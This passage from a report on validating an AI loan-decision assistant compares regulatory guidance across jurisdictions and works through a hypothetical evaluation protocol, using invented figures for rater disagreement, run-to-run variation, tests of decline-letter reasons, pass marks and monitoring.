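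A lender operating in all three countries could therefore face different formal expectations for the same assistant. The Singapore proposal is the most useful starting point for the lender's internal standard, because it was written with language models in mind and begins with the consequences of each use. The lender would still have to add its own methods for handling disagreement between raters. The table covers the main texts, along with Regulation B, which sets the binding US duty to give reasons for adverse credit decisions.

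| Source | Status | Disagreement between experts | Variation between runs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance of 2011 | Not binding, replaced in April 2026 | A difference from a benchmark isn't necessarily an error | Asks banks to account for uncertainty, but not to repeat runs | Documentation that an outsider can understand |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Not binding | Language models out of scope | Language models out of scope | Language models out of scope |
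| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Not binding, a guide for examiners | Not among its sixteen components | Non-determinism may shape validation, and expected variability may shape monitoring | A factor in classifying risk |
| Regulation B | Binding | Silent | Silent | Specific and accurate principal reasons |
| BIS paper | Not binding, research | Not its subject | Warns that explanations can be unstable | May be traded for performance, with safeguards |
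| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Silent | Consistent accuracy and robustness | Output that the deployer can interpret |
| UK SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations for some banks | No specific method | No specific number of runs | Part of assessing a model's complexity |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Not binding, proposed in November 2025 | No specific method | Testing and monitoring in proportion to risk | In proportion to risk |

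## A worked evaluation protocol for a lending assistant

Supervisors leave the lender to design its own test. Published evaluation frameworks offer more help, but none of those described below covers rater disagreement, variation between runs and the truth of explanations in one procedure. The protocol below is therefore a synthesis of the evidence, not an established standard, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

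### What published frameworks leave to the lender

NIST's draft on automated benchmarks covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. The draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, which researchers at Princeton University objected to. A lender could follow the draft and never learn which applicants would get a different decision on another run. The statistical report by Keller and colleagues separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question, but it deals with accuracy on benchmarks, not with the reasons given to an applicant for a decision.

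NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft starts from an organisation's own objectives, so the lender still has to choose its own measures and pass marks. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, thinks the draft could change how managers who rely on checklists see evaluation. NIST has also proposed a general standard for testing AI, but doesn't expect the draft of that standard to recommend specific methods. The guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover how to build a test, how to interpret the results, or the special problems of testing agents.

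The main US framework for financial firms is the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury describes as scalable to institutions of different sizes. It contains a questionnaire about a firm's use of AI and 230 control objectives grouped by stage, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists validation, monitoring and consumer protection among the framework's subjects. Neither summary describes a method for choosing the number of raters or for testing a stated reason, so a lender would need to check the full list of objectives before relying on the framework for either.

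The closest match is *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, from the consultancy Prometeia. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) propose that validation produce a package of evidence to support approval, conditional approval or rejection. They cover data, model design, performance, governance and IT, and include repeated runs. But they give no rule for setting the test size or pass mark, and no way to check whether a stated reason produced the decision.

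### A pilot and a final test

Suppose the hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a year. All its numbers and results below are invented.

The lender tests the assistant in two stages. For the pilot, it picks 100 past applications that look difficult, including the electrician's, and fixes the faults it finds. For the final test, it draws 1,000 other files at random from the past year and doesn't change the assistant until it has the results. The lender keeps the two sets separate because the assistant will look better than it is on files used to improve it.

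### 1. Write down the permitted use and the harms

The assistant may recommend approving, referring or declining applications for unsecured loans of up to $25,000. It may also draft decline letters, but it may not set interest rates. The lender hopes to send approvals without an officer's review, while an officer continues to sign every decline.

| Error | Harm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval | About $6,000 in unpaid debt | Below 0.5% of approvals, or an officer reviews them all |
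| Wrong decline | About $3,000, mostly to the applicant | An officer decides every decline |
| False reason in a letter | The applicant can't correct the real problem, and the lender breaks the law | A gate |

The 0.5% is the $30 cost of a review divided by the $6,000 loss it could prevent.

### 2. Choose a reference for each output

| Output | One right answer? | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Income and debts copied from documents | Yes | The figure on the page |
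| Debt ratio | Yes, once the lender has chosen the income | A recalculation |
| Continuing income | No | The range that the policy and the officers support |
| Recommendation on a clear file | Yes | The decision the officers share |
| Recommendation when permitted incomes lead to opposite decisions | No | "Refer" |
| Reason in a decline letter | Yes, what produced the decision | A test that changes the named fact |

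For the final test, clerks type out four figures from each file. The assistant copies 3,992 of the 4,000 correctly.

### 3. Recruit raters and keep their individual decisions

In the pilot, ten officers decide each file without seeing the assistant's recommendation or one another's answers. They also mark any other decision they could defend and write a line explaining their choice. The lender stores every answer with the officer's identity.

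At least eight officers agree on 70 of the 100 files. They split more evenly on the other 30. In 24 of those, some permitted income estimates put the applicant above the 40% limit and others put the applicant below it. Six officers approve the electrician's application, three refer it and one declines it.

Ten opinions on each of the 1,000 final files would cost too much, so one officer decides each file. If that officer and the assistant disagree, two more officers decide the file independently. In advance, the lender defines a recommendation as wrong if all three officers reject it or if it depends on a misread fact. If the officers split, the lender reports the recommendation separately as contested.

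The lender also plants 50 files with known errors in the officers' ordinary work. They catch 45.

### 4. Validate the judge

The lender wants a language model to check whether each letter gives a specific reason. It chooses a model from a different family than the assistant's and requires it to catch at least 90% of the letters that don't. Four officers score 200 letters, 60 of which lack a specific reason. The model passes 136 of the 140 good letters but catches only 48 of the 60 bad ones, or 80%. The lender therefore uses the model only to decide which letters the officers read first.

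The lender also has to test how the wording of the judge's prompt affects scores. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a finance benchmark, found that rephrasing prompts changed scores by an average of 3.6 points but hardly affected the ranking of the models. A stable ranking is good enough for choosing a model, but a 3.6-point change can easily decide whether an assistant reaches a fixed pass mark. Gibert and colleagues found signs that scores for documents graded in the same session shifted up or down together, so the lender should also mix good and bad letters across several sessions.

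### 5. Repeat the runs and change irrelevant details

In the pilot, the assistant reviews each file ten times. Its recommendation varies between runs on 18 files, and the officers had split on 15 of those. The assistant approves the electrician six times and declines her four times. Three of the declines rely on her 2025 income, and the fourth counts her car payment twice.

Before fixing the duplicate, the lender must find its source. Payzun and colleagues suggest rerunning a task with one component replaced. When the lender gives the assistant a hand-typed list of debts, the duplicate disappears, which suggests that the software that combines the documents caused it. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements, often because they couldn't tell which part of the system had failed.

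After the pilot, the lender makes three changes:

1. Software flags possible duplicate debts for an officer.
2. Software refers any file on which the two-year average and the latest year put the debt ratio on opposite sides of the limit.
3. The assistant reads every application three times. It refers the file if the three decisions differ, or if three declines give different main reasons.

The second rule always refers the electrician to an officer, who can ask for this year's bank deposits and then decide. The third rule is less reliable because an application with an even chance of approval or decline would still produce three matching decisions a quarter of the time.

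In the final test, one run means the complete procedure, including all three readings. The first run produces 600 approvals, 250 declines and 150 referrals.

| Reason for referral | Files |
|---|---|
| Permitted incomes lead to opposite decisions | 88 |
| The three readings gave different decisions | 31 |
| Three declines gave different main reasons | 14 |
| A document was missing | 17 |

The 14 applicants whose reasons changed don't get an automatic letter. An officer decides each case afresh and, if the answer is still no, writes the reasons for that decision.

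A second complete run changes the recommendation on ten of the 1,000 files, always to or from "refer". On 500 files, the lender also replaces the applicant's name with one that suggests another racial group. Four recommendations become harsher and three become milder. When the lender reruns the same files unchanged, three become harsher and two become milder. The test shows no clear shift against either group.

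### 6. Test the explanations

For each of the 250 decline letters, software changes the fact named as the main reason to a value that meets the policy, then runs the file again. The recommendation changes in 241 cases. The other nine letters also name a second reason that is enough for a decline, and changing both facts changes the recommendation. The lender finds no false main reasons, but with 250 letters the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, so an officer compares every letter with the record before signing it.

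The lender also checks 50 of the letters for omissions by changing facts that each letter doesn't mention and seeing whether the result changes. Two letters give high debts as the reason but leave out the debt that changed the result. As a condition of launch, the lender requires every letter to list the debts the assistant counted.

### 7. Apply gates and pass marks set beforehand

The lender wrote the requirements and the consequences of failure before the final test.

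| Test | Requirement | Result | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| False main reasons (gate) | None in 250 letters | None | Officers write all letters |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a document (gate) | None in 100 attempts | None | No launch |
| Shift against a racial group (gate) | None beyond ordinary variation | None found | No launch |
| Wrong approvals | None in 600 | One | Officers review all approvals |
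| Changed recommendations between two runs | At most 2% | 1% | Back to the pilot |
| Referrals | At most 20% | 15% | Back to the pilot |

The last column prevents an argument after the results arrive. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that nobody would answer when asked whether the company would withdraw its product over bad scores.

### The decision on approvals

The one wrong approval went to an applicant with a $280 monthly payment that the assistant had missed. One error in 600 gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.79% on the error rate. This is above the 0.5% limit, so officers continue to review every approval.

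The best estimate of the error rate is only 0.17%, but the test is too small to rule out a true rate of 0.79%. The lender approves about 6,000 loans a year, so at that higher rate unreviewed errors would cost about $284,000 a year, while reviewing every approval costs $180,000.

The assistant would have passed with one error in about 950 approvals. The lender can't add 350 files now that it has seen the result, but it can plan a new test of 950 approvals. It should also decide in advance how many attempts to allow, because an assistant whose error rate is exactly at the limit has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two separate tests.

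The new files will add little work because officers have to review approvals anyway. They will get through 950 in about two months. The lender should hide the assistant's recommendation until the officer has decided. Otherwise, officers may follow the assistant's mistakes, and the test will miss those mistakes.

Officers split on another 18 of the 600 approvals. Counting those as wrong would raise the assistant's errors from one to 19. Neither count is obviously correct, so the lender's report has to show both. In live use, an officer will read every approval, including cases like these.

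Only 70 of the approvals went to self-employed applicants like the electrician. None was wrong, but the upper bound on the error rate for that group is about 4%, so their approvals should stay under review even if the assistant passes the next test overall.

Among the 250 declines, six were wrong and 25 were contested. Officers should therefore decide these files themselves and not just sign the recommendation.

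### 8. Store what replay needs

*FinRiskAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk review, offers a good starting list of what to record. For each configuration, it records the exact model and revision, the settings, the output limit, the time, any retries and a digital fingerprint of the results file. It also keeps empty and unreadable answers in the total, so a model can't improve its score by failing to answer.

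That list identifies the system. To explain a decision about one applicant, the lender also needs the complete replay record for that application, including all three readings and the officer's decision and reasons. The lender can store one protected copy of each tax return and link to it from the logs, so fewer places hold private data.

Gibert and colleagues had the finished bank presentations but couldn't work out how much of the text a language model had written, because the archives didn't connect each presentation to its code, inputs and logs. To avoid this problem, the lender can pick five decisions each month and ask someone outside the project to reconstruct them from the records.

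### 9. Set the monitoring and the triggers for a new test

Each month the lender reruns 500 recent applications. At the 1% rate found in the test, about five recommendations would change, so eleven or more would trigger an investigation. The lender also tracks referrals and overturned recommendations, and plants new errors every quarter to check whether the officers catch them.

Payzun and colleagues recommend that firms treat a new model, instruction, search component or safeguard as a controlled change and test it on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk situations. The protocol below shows how the lender could do this.

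| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or version | The full final test, plus a comparison with the old version file by file |
| New instructions, policy search or document software | The pilot files, known failures and 200 random files, then the full test if over 2% of recommendations change |
| New credit policy | Officers' decisions on the affected files, then the tests that use them |
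| New judge or judge instructions | The judge's validation |
| New tax form, loan type or group of applicants | The full test on files of that kind |

A new model needs the most work because it may give different results even when the instructions are clear. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same transcripts using identical definitions and scales, but their scores differed substantially. More explicit scoring rules, if anything, increased the disagreement.

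### A one-page report

The people who approve the assistant need a short report that puts the decision at the top and each kind of evidence on its own line.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Launch, with officers reviewing all approvals and deciding all declines |
| **Permitted use** | Recommendations and draft letters for unsecured loans up to $25,000 |
| **Accuracy** | 8 of 4,000 copied figures wrong. 1 of 600 approvals wrong (upper bound 0.79%, limit 0.5%). 6 of 250 declines wrong |
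| **Self-employed applicants** | 0 of 70 approvals wrong (upper bound about 4%) |
| **Disagreement** | Officers split on 30 of 100 difficult files, and on 18 approvals and 25 declines in the final test |
| **Variation** | 10 of 1,000 recommendations changed on a second run. No clear shift when names changed |
| **Explanations** | No false main reason in 250 letters. 2 of 50 left out a deciding debt |
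| **Human review** | Officers caught 45 of 50 planted errors |
| **Worst failure** | Approved a loan after missing a $280 monthly payment |
| **Conditions** | Letters list every debt counted |
| **Next test** | After 950 more approvals, or after any listed change |

Combining the results into one number can hide a failed test, though a manager may prefer it. A practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues chose a single metric so that coworkers could understand the result. If the lender averaged the share of approvals that weren't wrong (99.8%), the share of recommendations that didn't change (99%) and the share of letters without a false main reason (100%), the combined score would be 99.6%. That looks like a clear pass, although the assistant failed the test for unreviewed approvals.

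An average also lets good results in one area offset bad results in another. A more consistent decision for one applicant doesn't make up for a false reason given to another. The remedies differ too. Officers can decide contested files, but if a reason is false, the lender has to fix the letters. Steunebrink (2026) similarly argues in *How to Create a Benchmark* that benchmarks should produce diagnostic results, not only an overall average.

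In *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025), three experts assessed underwriting decisions and explanations on 70 samples. The paper treats their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, as a sign of both how stable the explanations were and how well people understood them. This combines too much in one statistic, and an explanation can have both qualities without being faithful.

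### Cost and small lenders

The lender's test takes 2,150 officer reviews, which cost $64,500. Reading letters and running the models adds about $5,500, for a total of about $70,000. That is reasonable for a lender that could save much of the $180,000 it spends each year reviewing approvals.

Dropping the repeated runs would save little, because officers account for over 90% of the cost. It could also leave variation in the assistant's decisions undetected. In *QuantEval* (2026), three models' average scores on financial questions and reasoning had standard deviations below half a percentage point across three runs, but individual decisions can change even when averages are steady. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) found that, on seven of ten versions of a modelling task, the choice of model explained less than half of the variation between runs. That task gave agents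 much more to do, so small differences could grow.

The $70,000 test is harder to justify for a small lender. With 1,000 applications a year, the lender would spend $18,000 a year reviewing its 600 approvals, so the test would cost as much as almost four years of reviews. The lender should instead keep reviewing every approval and run only a small pilot, perhaps 100 files with three officers, for about $9,000. A pilot of that size can't show that the error rate is below 0.5%, but it can reveal double-counted debts, unstable decisions and false reasons.

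The Treasury framework is meant to work for community banks as well as multinationals, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. A small firm can use lighter controls, but it needs just as many approvals as a large one to prove a low error rate. Evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake", as a practitioner in the study by van der Maden and colleagues put it. None of the products in that study was for lending, but its participants included people at firms with fewer than five employees, and the researchers found that small and large organisations had similar problems. Small lenders have the same duty as large ones to give accurate reasons, so they can't skip the test of their letters to save money.

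### False precision

The upper bound of 0.79% and the limit of 0.5% are less exact than they look. The limit depends on an estimated loss of $6,000 per wrong approval. The lender can work out how wrong that estimate would have to be to change the decision. At a loss of about $3,800, the limit would rise to 0.79% and the assistant would just pass. If the lender's records make a figure that low implausible, the decision is sound even though the estimate is rough. Otherwise, the lender should improve the estimate before paying for a bigger test.

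The calculation also assumes that future applicants resemble those in the sample and that officers recognise wrong approvals. Adding decimal places to the results would not make either assumption more reliable, so the report should give counts alongside percentages and name the assumptions that, if false, could reverse the decision.

### Tests that model updates overtake

A supplier may replace the model soon after the lender finishes testing it. The lender can't assume that a more capable replacement will be more reliable. The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily across 14 models from early 2024 to late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

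The lender can reuse most of what it paid for when it evaluates the new version. The officers decided the files without seeing the old model's recommendations, so the lender can compare the new version's recommendations with the same decisions. It needs new reviews only where the new version disagrees with the first officer and the file doesn't already have three opinions. One team interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said keeping its evaluation materials had saved weeks of work.

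The old files become less useful if developers keep adjusting the assistant to do well on them. The lender should therefore keep the final test files away from the development team and replace some of them each time. It should use only new files when testing whether officers can stop reviewing approvals. If versions change too quickly for the lender to collect the 950 approvals it needs from any one of them, officers have to keep reviewing approvals.
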